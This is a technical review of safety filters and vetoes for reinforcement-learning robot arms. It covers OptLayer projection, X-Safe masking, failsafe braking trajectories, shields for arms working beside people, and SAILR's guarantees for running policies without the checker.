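Continuing the episode also removes the incentive this system would otherwise have to collide early and avoid further penalties. Each ordinary step gets a penalty equal to the distance from the goal, so at half a metre and with a discount factor of 0.99, 23 steps add up to more than the collision penalty of 10. Since the episode continues, a collision only adds to the total penalty.

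With SAC as the learning algorithm, the arm succeeded in 97.6%, 86.4% and 89.0% of attempts on three tasks. Learning can therefore work under this rule, but Luo and colleagues did not compare the rule with ending the episode. Their main contribution is a way to reuse the longer episodes. After each one, a planner searches for a shorter path through the configurations the arm visited and gives that path to the learner as an example to imitate. This raised success to 98.6%, 97.6% and 93.8%, and cut training time by about a fifth.

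The planner assumes that the arm can move between neighbouring points without a collision. This isn't always true, and the learners given planned examples had more collisions in total than those without them. A system with a checker could test each connection before using it.

### Projecting to the nearest allowed action

Projection changes the proposed action as little as possible. In *OptLayer*, a program placed between the policy and the arm, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, find the executed action $a^*$ from the proposed action $\tilde a$ by solving

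$$a^* = \arg\min_x \tfrac12 \|x-\tilde a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Gx \le h$$

Each row of $G$ and $h$ is one linear limit. The single joint in the example has two, $x \le 6$ and $-x \le 10$. For a six-joint UR5 arm, Pham and colleagues used 36 limits on joint position, speed and torque, and 20 on collisions.

Obstacles don't naturally produce linear limits, and a careless projection can be dangerous. If the joint could turn by up to 15 degrees and the policy proposed +13, the target would be 48 degrees. The nearest free configuration would be 49 degrees, but the arm would have to pass through the post to reach it.

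*OptLayer* avoids this by limiting how fast the distance $d$ between the arm and an obstacle may shrink:

$$\dot d \ge -\xi\,\frac{d-d_m}{d_M-d_m}$$

The rule limits the arm's approach speed once $d$ falls below $d_M$. The limit drops from $\xi$ at $d_M$ to half of $\xi$ midway to the safety distance $d_m$, and to zero at $d_m$. If the arm is closer than $d_m$, it has to move away. In the example, the rule might slow the arm well before 41 degrees.

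In simulation, no learner that used *OptLayer* had a collision. A real UR5 then learned to reach a fixed target beside a cake and never hit the cake during six hours of training.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues describe practical drawbacks of projection from their own tests. Small rounding errors sometimes made the optimisation problem unsolvable, so the program needed a backup action. Projected actions also tend to end at the edge of the allowed region, which leaves less room for the next action. With proposals spread around +8 degrees as before, about 98% of the executed movements would be exactly +6 degrees, and the arm could then turn no further towards the post.

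### Masking, and how *X-Safe* does it

Masking restricts the policy's choices before it acts. When there are only a few possible actions, the program can remove the unsafe ones. With continuous actions, it has to map the full range of actions onto the allowed range.

Krasowski and colleagues tried a simple version that requires the ranges of proposed and allowed actions to have the same centre. The allowed range in the example is −10 to +6 degrees, so the largest usable range centred on zero is −6 to +6. Every proposal is therefore multiplied by 0.6, which reduces +8 to +4.8 but also changes −10, which was already allowed, to −6. Their survey found 47 works with hard safety guarantees. Three of these concerned robot arms, and none of the three used masking.

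Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, have since developed a masking method for arms. At each step, the program builds a region of joint space that is probably free of collisions and shrinks the proposed action to fit inside it:

1. The program starts with a box around the current configuration, as wide as the largest permitted step. For a Franka arm, this is 0.015 radians (0.86 degrees) either way in each joint.
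2. It draws 1,024 random configurations in the box, adds 28 around the current and proposed configurations, and tests them all for collisions.
3. If few enough collide, the program accepts the region.
4. Otherwise, it searches along the line from the current configuration to each colliding one, finds the last free point, and cuts off everything beyond it with a flat boundary. It then draws new samples from what is left, for up to 12 rounds.
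5. The program scales down the proposed action $a$ according to how much of the box remains in that direction:

$$a^{safe} = \frac{\text{distance to the edge of the region}}{\text{distance to the edge of the box}}\; a$$

In the example, the distances are 6 and 10 degrees, so +8 becomes +4.8. A safe proposal of +5 also shrinks, to +3. Unlike in the simpler version, turns away from the post stay the same. If the policy keeps proposing +8, each step covers 80% of the remaining distance, so the arm slows down as it approaches the limit.

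The region is flat-sided and convex, so when the arm moves straight from one configuration inside it to another, the whole path stays inside, not just the target. The region may still contain a few collisions. The settings aim for 99.5% confidence that less than 2% of its volume is in collision, which requires about 2,120 samples under the paper's formula if the logarithm is natural. With 1,024 samples, the formula supports only about 92% confidence.

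If the region fails the test after 12 rounds, the arm moves towards the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region, which usually takes the arm away from obstacles. This fallback was active in only about 4% of steps, but when Beaudin and colleagues replaced it with a stop, the success rate fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

*X-Safe* was tested on a simulated Franka arm that had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin. The arm used a policy trained earlier from demonstrations. *X-Safe* was compared with RAIL, which corrects actions using a simplified model of the arm.

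| Method | Success | Steps in collision | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 steps |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 steps |
| *X-Safe* | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 steps |

*X-Safe* changed the action in 54% of steps, compared with 22% for RAIL, but most of *X-Safe*'s changes only slowed the arm. Frequent corrections therefore don't necessarily mean poor performance.

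Another test used a real seven-joint xArm7 and an obstacle that was absent during training, with 25 trials in each condition. The policy alone collided in all 25 trials, though it succeeded in 13. With *X-Safe*, it succeeded in 11 and had no collisions. Successful trials took 97 seconds with *X-Safe* and 54 without it. In the failed trials with *X-Safe*, the policy repeatedly moved the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback moved it away.

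In these experiments, Beaudin and colleagues added *X-Safe* only after training. They expect that training with it would reduce the loss in performance, but they have not tested this.

### Changing the action before an emergency stop

A system with an emergency stop may let the arm begin a movement that it can't finish. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) studies an arm whose controller splits each of the policy's actions into many small steps. Before each step, the controller checks that the arm could still stop safely afterwards. This controller would let the +8 degree turn begin normally, then brake the arm before it reached the post. Such stops are safe, but they are abrupt and waste time.

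Their solution is to check the whole action, plus a safe stop at the end, before the arm starts moving. If the check fails, "proactive replacement" draws random actions until one passes, while "proactive projection" sends the arm to the end of the longest clear stretch of the straight line towards the target. If the method used finds no action, the arm takes a neutral one, such as standing still. With either method, the original controller still checks every small step.

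On a simulated six-joint arm working near a person, replacement and projection each made emergency stops about ten times less frequent. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. On a benchmark with a simple mobile robot, replacement helped less because random draws often failed to find a safe action. Random replacement is therefore less dependable when few actions are safe.

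### Which action should the learner store?

When the program changes an action, the learner can store either the action the policy proposed or the action the arm executed. In the projection example, the policy proposed +8 degrees and the arm executed +6 degrees. Either record would have the same next state, 41 degrees.

Storing +8 treats the checker as part of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* distinguishes this from making the safeguard part of the policy. The record is accurate as long as the checker stays in place, because proposing +8 leads to 41 degrees. But so does proposing +7 or +10, so nothing teaches the learner to prefer an action that the checker would accept. Masking turns different proposals into different actions, since +8 becomes +4.8 and +9 becomes +5.4. With random replacement, +8 has a different result each time, and the learner gives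 it roughly the average value of all the safe actions.

Storing +6 records what the arm did but gives the learner no information about +8. It can also cause problems for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, whose updates assume that the current policy chose the actions. That assumption is false if the policy would almost never propose +6. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC suit these records better because they can learn from actions that came from elsewhere.

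Pham and colleagues compared these choices on the simulated UR5, using TRPO, an on-policy algorithm. They measured how much training each choice took to reach an average reward of 700. The step counts in the table are estimates based on the average episode lengths.

| What the learner stores | Episodes | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, a collision ends the episode | 5,350 | 470,000 | 7 h 53 min |
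| Proposed action | 4,950 | 495,000 | 8 h 49 min |
| Executed action | never reached | – | – |
| Both, with a penalty on the proposed action | 3,250 | 325,000 | 5 h 48 min |

The learner that stored only executed actions failed, probably because those actions were too far from what the policy would have proposed. The fastest learner used each step twice, first learning from the proposed action, with a penalty for how far it broke the limits, and then from the executed action, with the full reward.

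Krasowski and colleagues tested the same choices on a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections for both replacement and projection. Storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, which usually changes the action more. Without penalties, random replacement did better on average than projection or masking. But the quadrotor moved in a plane and had only two action values. On a seven-joint arm, a random safe action will usually be much less relevant to the task.

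A penalty for being corrected encourages the learner to propose +6 rather than +8. The penalty can be fixed or, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes, grow with the size of the correction. At 0.1 per degree, proposing +8 would reduce the reward by 0.2 and proposing +10 would reduce it by 0.4, so the penalty also indicates which way to change the proposals.

The right penalty size is hard to find. In one of Thumm and colleagues' tasks, where a simulated robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, a penalty of 0.01 for each emergency intervention had no effect. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot avoided interventions at the expense of the task. The trade-off was milder in Wagener and colleagues' simulated running robot, where larger penalties made the learner safe sooner but lowered its reward.

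Correcting rejected actions needn't lower the performance a policy can eventually reach. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a policy trained without regard to the filter can eventually perform as well with the filter on as one trained with the safety limits in mind. The result applies to performance at the end of training, so it doesn't show which method learns fastest.

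### Compared with ending the episode

The results from Pham and colleagues are the closest to a direct comparison with termination. Their uncorrected learner's episodes ended at a collision with a penalty of 100, which gave it much the same information as a veto that ends the episode. Correcting actions without a penalty took fewer episodes but slightly more steps and almost an hour longer, so correction doesn't guarantee faster learning. The version with both records and a penalty was faster on every measure, but part of that gain came from learning twice from each step.

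Continuing the episode after a refusal gives the learner more data per episode, and the gain grows with how often the checker refuses. In the UR5 experiment, corrected episodes lasted 100 steps and uncorrected ones averaged 88, a gain of only 14%. The gain is far larger in the earlier example of a 40-step task where the checker refuses one proposal in five. However, ending the episode gives the learner a clear warning about the refused action, while correcting the action does so only if the program adds a penalty.

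The methods also differ in what they require from the engineer and the computer:

| Response | Extra computation | What the engineer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| End the episode | none | a reset |
| Stay still | none | a penalty and a way out if the arm gets stuck |
| Random valid action | one check per draw | a limit on the number of draws |
| Pull the target back | one check per attempt | a rule for shrinking the action |
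| Project | 4 ms per step in *OptLayer* | distances, linear limits and a backup action |
| Mask with *X-Safe* | up to about 12,600 collision tests per action | a fast simulator of the scene and a fallback |

Random draws take little computation only when most actions are safe. For a seven-joint arm, if half of each joint's range is allowed independently of the others, only one draw in 128 passes. *X-Safe* requires many more tests than the simpler methods, and runs them even when the proposed action is safe. At the speed that Sui and colleagues measured, 12,600 tests would take about 25 ms, which is fast enough for a policy that acts ten times a second but too slow for a motor controller.

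Pulling the target back is probably the best first choice for an arm with a yes-or-no checker, because it needs only a short loop around the existing check and keeps the arm moving in the proposed direction. Projection makes more sense if the program already calculates distances to obstacles, and *X-Safe* if a fast simulator of the scene is available.

Ending the episode still makes sense when the learner would gain little from continuing. If the arm has dropped the plug or reached a dead end, a small correction will not save the attempt. If the arm and the checker keep counteracting each other, as in the failed *X-Safe* trials, a reset at least gives the learner new experience. Ending the episode is also reasonable in a simulation where resets take almost no time, tasks are short and the checker seldom rejects an action. Losing the remaining steps then matters little, and the engineer does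 not have to decide which action to store.

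## What the veto guarantees during training, and what moving people add

The veto is meant to keep the arm from hitting things while its policy is still bad, whatever the program does with a rejected action. It guarantees that no action the arm executes causes a collision, provided that the arm starts in a safe state, the checker's model of the arm and the scene is right, the arm follows its commands, and a safe next action always exists. This holds even if the policy is untrained or adversarial, because the arm executes only actions that have passed the check.

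Beaudin and colleagues tested *X-Safe* on a real seven-joint arm. A person using a hand controller deliberately steered the arm at boxes on a table, and *X-Safe* stopped the arm or moved it away.

### When a condition fails

An arm that starts in an unsafe state may have no safe action to choose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, by Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, describes a simulated arm trained only to avoid obstacles. The arm started in random states, usually already in motion. After training, it still collided in 6% to 9% of two-second episodes, partly because some of those starts made a collision unavoidable.

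If the checker's model is wrong, the checker passes unsafe actions. This can happen, for example, when an object is missing from the map or when a screwdriver slips in the gripper after the program has recorded its position.

An arm that doesn't follow its commands exactly uses up part of its safety margin. In *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, Kiemel and Kröger set a margin of 10 mm for several simulated robots. None of them collided, but one came within 1.9 mm of a collision. The checker tested the commanded positions only 100 times a second, and the actual motion lagged slightly behind them. Together these errors used up 8.1 mm of the margin.

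The last condition fails when every action is unsafe. *OptLayer*, the projection method described earlier, has no solution if its limits conflict, such as when one obstacle requires the arm to move left and another requires it to move right. Kiemel and colleagues compared OptLayer with their own method in a simplified scene with two moving obstacles. An untrained policy ran for an average of 36 seconds before a collision when using OptLayer and 855 seconds when using their method, which also changed fewer actions.

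Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) describes another method with this weakness. The method restricts the policy to movements that respect the limits at that instant. In simulation, it kept air-hockey arms within their limits except for small violations caused by acting in discrete time steps. The developers say this makes each step safe but can't guarantee safety in the long run. Their example is an animal that avoids each predator at every moment and still ends up surrounded.

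### Small error rates add up

Suppose the checker wrongly accepts an unsafe action once in 100,000 checks. A training run of 600,000 steps would then contain about six unsafe moves on average, and the chance that it contains none would be about 1 in 400. For a 95% chance of no unsafe moves, the error rate would have to be below about 1 in 12 million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 35 million tests with no false accepts.

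The estimate of six assumes the errors fall on the learner's actions at random, but training can steer the learner toward them. Suppose a post is missing from the map, and the route through it takes 30 steps where the safe route takes 40. With a reward of −1 per step, the shorter route scores better. The checker blocks the other dangerous shortcuts but not this one, so the learner can come to favor it just by repeating what has scored well, without any information about the checker. If it finds the shortcut halfway through a run of 6,000 episodes, the run may contain 3,000 unsafe moves instead of six.

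A hard collision would normally prevent this, because the arm would stop and never reach the goal. The risk is greater for damage that doesn't affect the reward, such as scraping a cable or pushing a cup aside. A separate penalty for contact detected by a sensor would help, since the sensor doesn't depend on the checker's map.

Random errors can also add up at a single spot. If camera noise lets one in 1,000 identical bad proposals through, a policy that repeats the proposal ten times a second will get it accepted after 100 seconds on average.

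Beaudin and colleagues explain how their guarantee weakens as actions accumulate. At each step, *X-Safe* approves a region of joint space, and their settings allow a chance $\delta$ of 0.5% that more than 2% of the region is in collision. Over $n$ actions, the chance that this happens at least once is at most $n\delta$. This bound is 5% after 10 actions and 100% after 200, at which point it guarantees nothing. Their simulated episodes averaged 1,057 steps. They point out that policies usually plan only a few actions at a time and that a smaller $\delta$ can compensate, but a training run is still a long sequence of actions.

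The measured results were much better than this limit, with about 0.4 colliding steps per simulated episode. The real arm completed the 25 collision-free runs described earlier, then 20 more in which a camera located the obstacle. But 45 collision-free runs can't rule out a collision rate of up to about 6%.

### Why the next configuration is not enough

A moving arm can't stop instantly, so it may be unable to avoid a collision even though its next configuration is free. Take the one-metre arm and the post again. The checker lets the arm turn as far as 41 degrees. The joint is turning at 2 radians per second, about 115 degrees per second, and can brake at 10 radians per second squared. Stopping takes

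$$t = \frac{v}{a} = \frac{2}{10} = 0.2\ \text{s} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{4}{20} = 0.2\ \text{rad}$$

which is about 11.5 degrees. If the checker tests only where the arm will be 4 milliseconds later, it looks less than half a degree ahead. It accepts the movement at 30, 35 and 40 degrees and rejects it at 41, when the arm can no longer stop before 52 degrees. The arm has to start braking at 29.5 degrees.

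The arm needs more distance when a person is moving nearby. During those 0.2 seconds, a point on the arm 0.8 m from the joint travels 16 cm, and a person moving at 2 m/s covers 40 cm. If the two are moving toward each other, the arm has to start braking while they are still at least 56 cm apart.

| Joint speed | Stopping time | Arm travels | Person travels | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rad/s | 0.2 s | 16 cm | 40 cm | 56 cm |
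| 1 rad/s | 0.1 s | 4 cm | 20 cm | 24 cm |
| 0.5 rad/s | 0.05 s | 1 cm | 10 cm | 11 cm |

Halving the arm's speed cuts its stopping distance to a quarter, so a slow arm can work much closer to people. Most of the distance it must still keep allows for the person's movement.

These gaps are slightly too small, because deceleration takes time to build up. If the deceleration can increase by at most 400 radians per second cubed, the first row becomes 0.225 seconds and 63 cm. The required gap also grows if several joints turn the same way or if the measurement of the person's position arrives late.

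The program also has to allow for the time until its next check. If it checks only once per action and an action lasts 0.2 seconds, the person may move another 40 cm and the arm another 32 cm before braking begins, so the gap in the first row grows from 56 to 128 cm. With a check every 4 milliseconds, it grows to only about 57 cm. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024) therefore run 25 checks during each action in *Human-Robot Gym*, a set of simulated tasks that arms perform with people. They say a single check before a 0.2-second action would be very restrictive.

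### Always holding a way to stop

Checking an endless series of future actions is impossible, since the policy hasn't chosen them yet. The solution is to make sure that the arm always has a failsafe trajectory, a movement that the program has already checked and that ends in a safe stop. It works as follows:

1. The arm starts at rest, clear of all obstacles.
2. Before each short interval, the program takes the next piece of the movement the policy wants and adds braking to a full stop.
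3. If the whole combination passes the check, the arm executes the first piece and keeps the new braking movement in reserve.
4. If it fails, the arm executes the braking movement it already has in reserve.

The proof is by induction. At the start, the arm is at rest and safe. If it has a verified way to stop at one step, it also has one at the next, because either the new combination passed the check or the arm is following the old one. It therefore has a verified way to stop at every step, whatever the policy. The reserve movement also supplies the safe next action that the guarantee requires, provided that standing still is safe.

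Kiemel and Kröger call this reserve movement an alternative safe behaviour. Their policy chooses an acceleration for each joint every 0.1 seconds, from a range that keeps the joint within its position, speed and acceleration limits. The next 0.1 seconds and the braking that would follow are then run in a physics simulator to check for collisions and excessive torque.

They tested this on one to three industrial arms and on humanoid robots, including an invented one with four arms. The task was to touch as many target points as possible in eight seconds. Without the check, an untrained policy for a two-armed humanoid caused a collision in 75% of episodes, and a fully trained one still did so in 64.8%. With the check, neither caused any collisions. After training, the protected policy reached 16.1 targets per episode, compared with 18.6 for the unprotected one. Calculating the protected policy's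 rewards from commanded positions instead of measured ones raised that average to 17.6.

When the motors' torque limits were reduced by 40%, a single arm with only the collision check exceeded them in 52.3% of episodes. Adding the torque check prevented this in every episode, but the arm reached 8.2 targets instead of 8.9.

Kiemel and Kröger also ran a trained policy on a real KUKA arm. After training, they turned a monitor in front of the arm so that it blocked a target, and the arm braked before touching the monitor. The computer needed at most 1.6 seconds to calculate eight seconds of movement for one arm, but 12.9 seconds for the four-armed robot, which is too slow for real use.

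The inductive part of the paper's guarantee is formal, but it assumes that the simulator predicts the motion correctly. The paper also doesn't prove that a 10 mm margin covers what happens between the simulator's distance tests. It excludes obstacles that move on their own and suggests using virtual walls to keep the arm out of areas that contain them.

### An arm beside a moving person

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) extends the argument to workspaces shared with people. It simulates a six-joint arm on a table where a person comes to work. Five times a second, the policy chooses a new target configuration, moving each joint by up to 0.4 radians. If the arm would hit the table in that configuration, the program draws random actions until it finds one that avoids the table. The shield then checks the movement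 250 times a second, taking about 0.5 milliseconds per check.

The program can't predict what a person will do, so it calculates everywhere the person could be before the arm stops. It encloses each body part in a capsule large enough to cover any movement at up to 2 m/s, plus the measurement error. It also encloses the path of each arm link in capsules. The program allows the movement if no arm capsule touches a body capsule at any time before the arm stops. Otherwise, the arm brakes along its planned path, which keeps it within the space the program has checked.

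The numbers in the stopping example are theirs, except for the 0.8 m distance. In normal movement, they limit acceleration to 2 radians per second squared. At that rate, the arm would take one second to stop from top speed, during which the person could cover 2 m. The failsafe trajectory therefore brakes five times as hard.

Training lasted up to 600,000 steps, or about 30 million checks, so even an error rate of one in a million would cause about 30 false accepts. The design therefore relies on capsules that provably contain the arm and the person, rather than on a low error rate in tests. The proof assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly and that the error in measuring the person's position stays within a known limit.

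In the first experiment, the goals were random. Without the shield, about 20% of episodes contained a safety-critical collision, which over 6,000 episodes would be about 1,200 collisions. With the shield, there were none. Both policies eventually reached the goal in about 65% of episodes, though the unshielded one learned slightly faster. With the shield, another 25% of episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way. In the remaining 10%, the person walked into the arm after it had stopped.

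Thumm and Althoff call that last case a safe collision. They guarantee that the arm will be at rest before a person can touch it, so the guarantee permits contact with a stationary arm.

In the second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal. The unprotected arm hit the person in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% of episodes during the second half, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded arm learned to go around the person. Thumm and Althoff explain that the shield prevents collisions that would end the episode, which gives the learner more chances to find a detour.

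The unprotected learner may also have had an incentive to end episodes early, since each step before the goal gave a reward of −1 and a collision carried no extra penalty. But Thumm and Althoff also tried penalizing collisions heavily and letting the policy act more often, and neither change improved training, so the incentive is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Both experiments ran in simulation and used a single recording of a person, which the program shifted by up to 20 cm and one second. This limits what they show about learning, since another person might block the arm in ways the policy has never seen. It matters less for the guarantee, which covers any movement below the speed limit.

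### When a stopped arm is not safe

Stopping is not enough if something can hit the arm while it stands still. Kiemel and colleagues therefore replaced braking with a learned backup policy that moves the arm out of the way. Before each action, a simulator runs that action followed by the backup policy. If the simulation results in a collision, the arm takes the backup policy's action instead.

The tests used three simulated scenes. In the first, a model space station and an asteroid circled the arm on fixed orbits. In the second, balls flew at the arm from random directions. In the third, a person reached for random points and ignored the arm. The table gives the average time until a collision when the main policy acted at random.

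| Protection | Orbiting objects | Thrown balls | Reaching person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 s | 3.3 s | 3.4 s |
| Simulate the next action only | 2.7 s | 3.6 s | 3.7 s |
| Braking in reserve | 13.9 s | 21.3 s | 31.9 s |
| Evasion, simulated 0.5 s ahead | 170 s | 64 s | 63 s |
| Evasion, simulated 2 s ahead | over 2,000 s | 160 s | 72 s |

Checking only the next action made almost no difference. Braking prevented the arm from hitting itself or the table, so all the remaining collisions were with moving objects. Evasion did much better, especially when the simulator looked further ahead.

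The braking results are consistent with the zero safety-critical collisions that Thumm and Althoff report, because the papers define collisions differently. Kiemel and colleagues count a ball that hits a stationary arm as a collision, while Thumm and Althoff count only contact with an arm that is still moving.

For the evasive method, Kiemel and colleagues guarantee that the arm never collides if the simulation matches reality and the program finds a collision-free evasive movement at least once every $N+1$ steps, where $N$ is the number of backup steps it simulates. If the program goes longer than that without finding one, the arm runs out of checked motion. The guarantee follows from these conditions, but the first condition fails when a person's next movement is unknown. When the researchers made the person's movements predictable, the last figure in the table rose from 72 seconds to more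 than 2,000.

Simulating even half a second ahead took longer than the movement itself, which is too slow for a real arm. Neural networks trained to estimate the risk of a collision were used instead, and needed less than a fifth of the available time. The networks provide no formal guarantee, and the engineer has to choose how much risk to accept. Next to the reaching person, one trained policy touched 0.79 targets per second and had a collision every 96 seconds on average. With a stricter risk limit, it touched 0.49 targets per second and had a collision every 191 seconds. In a different task, dropping balls into moving hoops, the average time to a collision beside the person was more than 20,000 seconds, so the collision rate depends heavily on the task.

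Neither rate for the reaching task would be acceptable near a real person. Evasion is more useful for protecting the arm from moving objects than for protecting people. A formal guarantee of people's safety still depends on the arm slowing down or stopping.

### Working closer to people

An arm that has to stop before every possible contact can't hand anything over. *Human-Robot Gym* therefore has a second mode, in which the arm slows to 5 mm per second before a person can touch it. Thumm and colleagues trained policies on six of its eight tasks with the shield active. The policies learned to reach targets and to pick up and place objects. When they received an extra reward for imitating an expert program, their success rate at picking and placing was nearly 100%. None learned to take an object from a person or to stack blocks with a person, even though the shield makes it possible to practise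 such tasks safely.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) allows contact at speeds above 5 mm per second, which is very slow, as long as the contact energy stays below the level that causes pain or injury. Its program, SARA shield, also calculates whether the arm could trap a hand against the table or only push it away. For a tool with an edge, the limit is 0.02 joules for a trapped hand and 0.375 joules for a free one. If the arm's effective mass is 4.3 kg, as at the contact point in one of the paper's tests, these limits correspond to speeds of about 10 and 42 cm per second.

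When a person worked beside a real six-joint arm, SARA shield let the arm complete 93.7% of the movement it would have made without protection. The earlier rule of stopping before any contact allowed 55.9%. The arm was moving between fixed pick-up points and not learning, but a learning arm should benefit in the same way because it would spend less of its training time waiting.

The researchers also had the arm hit a force sensor 100 times and a pendulum 150 times, and no result exceeded its limit. To gain this speed, they make more assumptions than before. The program must have a record of every fixed surface that could trap a person, and the person must not actively move into a painful contact. They also assume that people approach at no more than 1.6 m/s, whereas the 2022 shield allowed for 2 m/s. The newer guarantee therefore would not cover someone who stumbles towards the arm at 1.8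 m/s.

### Safety filters in 2026

Two newer projects apply this kind of filter to pretrained policies that use camera images and written instructions to control an arm. These policies are no longer learning, but the filter doesn't depend on whether the policy is still changing.

The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the arm's joint speeds 150 times a second so that neither the arm nor anything it holds approaches an obstacle too fast. In 1,600 simulated episodes, it raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. Task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5% overall, though it fell in one of the four groups of tasks. When the filter ignored the object in the gripper, only 76.7% of episodes had no collisions.

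In principle, a filter that covers the whole arm and has a complete model of the scene should prevent every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues trace the collisions that still occurred to cases where these conditions did not hold. The cameras never saw some obstacles, and some objects slipped in the gripper. The simulator also registered contact with invisible shapes slightly larger than the objects, which pushed the arm off its commanded path.

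They also tested a real Franka arm while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. In one continuous trial, the arm put a banana in a bowl twice without a collision. They acknowledge that the filter can't handle obstacles above a certain speed, because its map is always slightly out of date and the arm's speed is limited. The program recalculates its safety limits 40 times a second, and a person moving at 2 m/s covers 5 cm between updates.

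*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a filter that protects the gripper, wrist and forearm from a single moving object. In simulation, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6% of episodes to 27.3%. A small real arm touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it.

The method's proof assumes a stationary object, exact measurements, a safe start and an available safe action at every moment. Agarwal and Raghunathan say that the real system doesn't meet these assumptions and treat the drop in collisions as an experimental result. The program updates the object's position about four times a second. The simulated objects moved at no more than 5 cm/s, so they travelled at most just over 1 cm between updates, whereas a person moving at 2 m/s would travel 50 cm. When the program finds no safe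 action, it executes the policy's original one because it has no failsafe trajectory in reserve.

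## After training: removing the veto or keeping it

A training run without collisions shows that the checker worked, but it doesn't show that the policy is safe. Suppose a trained policy still proposes a colliding movement once in every 50 actions and the checker refuses every one. The training log contains no collisions, as it would for a policy that never proposes one. If the engineer then removes the checker, about 55% of 40-step attempts will include a colliding movement.

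There can be good reasons to remove the veto after training. A checker may rely on equipment that exists only in the laboratory, such as a motion-capture system, or on more computing power than the working robot has. Wagener and colleagues designed a training method for this situation and proved a limit on how unsafe the policy can be without the veto.

### SAILR

The method, SAILR, requires a backup policy that keeps the robot safe when it begins in one of its usual starting states. The backup policy doesn't have to be good at the task. For an arm, it could brake to a stop.

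SAILR's checker compares the risk of a proposed action with the risk of handing over to the backup policy at once. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the estimated chance of eventual failure if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the backup policy $\mu$. Let $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ be the estimate if it follows the backup policy immediately. The checker vetoes the action if

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

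where $\eta$ is the extra risk that the engineer tolerates. For example, if braking now carries a 1% chance of hitting a shelf and the proposed action followed by braking carries 3%, the checker vetoes the action when $\eta$ is 0 and accepts it when $\eta$ is 0.05.

If the arm is already moving so fast that it will hit the shelf whatever it does, every action is equally risky, so SAILR's checker accepts them all, whereas a checker with a fixed risk limit would reject them. Because SAILR's comparison always leaves at least one acceptable action, it meets the condition under which any penalty above zero is enough.

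A standard learning algorithm supplies the policy during training, and each veto ends the learner's episode as described earlier. When the training budget runs out, the engineer runs the learned policy without the checker or the backup policy.

### What SAILR guarantees without the checker

The theorem assumes a penalty of 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, and it limits both the loss of reward and the chance of failure. For the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and any policy $\pi^*$ that an engineer might compare it with, the limit on lost reward is

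$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon$$

$V$ is the discounted total reward from the starting states, and $P(\pi^*)$ is the chance that the best policy, $\pi^*$, would trigger a veto, with early vetoes counting for more. If the best route passes 8 mm from a shelf and the checker requires 10 mm, training never reveals how good that route is. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. If $P(\pi^*)$ is 1%, this term allows a loss of 2. At 50% it allows a loss of 100, so the guarantee rules out no outcome.

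The last term, $\varepsilon$, measures how far the learned policy's score falls below the best possible score in the training task, where every veto ends the episode.

The limit on failure is

$$F(\hat\pi) \le \bar Q(\mu) + \frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

leaving out a cap on $\sigma+\eta$ that makes no difference at ordinary discount factors. $F(\hat\pi)$ is the chance that the policy fails when it runs alone, and $\bar Q(\mu)$ is the checker's estimate of the backup policy's own chance of failing from the start. The middle term allows for a small extra risk at every step: $\eta$ is the risk that the checker tolerates on purpose, and $\sigma$ is the amount by which its estimates may be too low at each step.

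The error $\varepsilon$ appears here because a policy that still triggers vetoes loses at least the penalty each time. If its score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, its chance of triggering a veto is at most $\varepsilon$ divided by the penalty, or $\varepsilon$ when the penalty is 1. A policy behaves identically with and without the checker until the first veto, so the failure rate without the checker can't exceed the failure rate with it plus the share of episodes that contain a veto. This argument holds for any checker.

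The failure bound is hard to use as a number. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 is only 1% of the highest possible total of 100, but at that value the bound allows the policy to fail every time. To keep the $\varepsilon$ term below a 1% chance of failure, the learner would have to come within 0.01 of the best score, which an engineer usually doesn't know. The bound divides $\varepsilon$ by the penalty, so a larger penalty helps. The bound also discounts late failures. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always fails at step 500 has an $F$ of only 0.007.

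### Running the policies alone

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot that earned reward for moving fast around a circle wider than its allowed area. The backup policy braked the robot. With SAILR, the robot broke the limits far less often during training than with the comparison methods, and the trained policies did better when they ran without the backup policy.

One version of the checker assumed the robot had half its real mass. When its risk estimate counted only actual failures, this version let violations accumulate during training and made learning unstable. An estimate that rose gradually as the robot approached the boundary largely fixed both problems. For an arm, the natural equivalent of distance to the boundary would be clearance.

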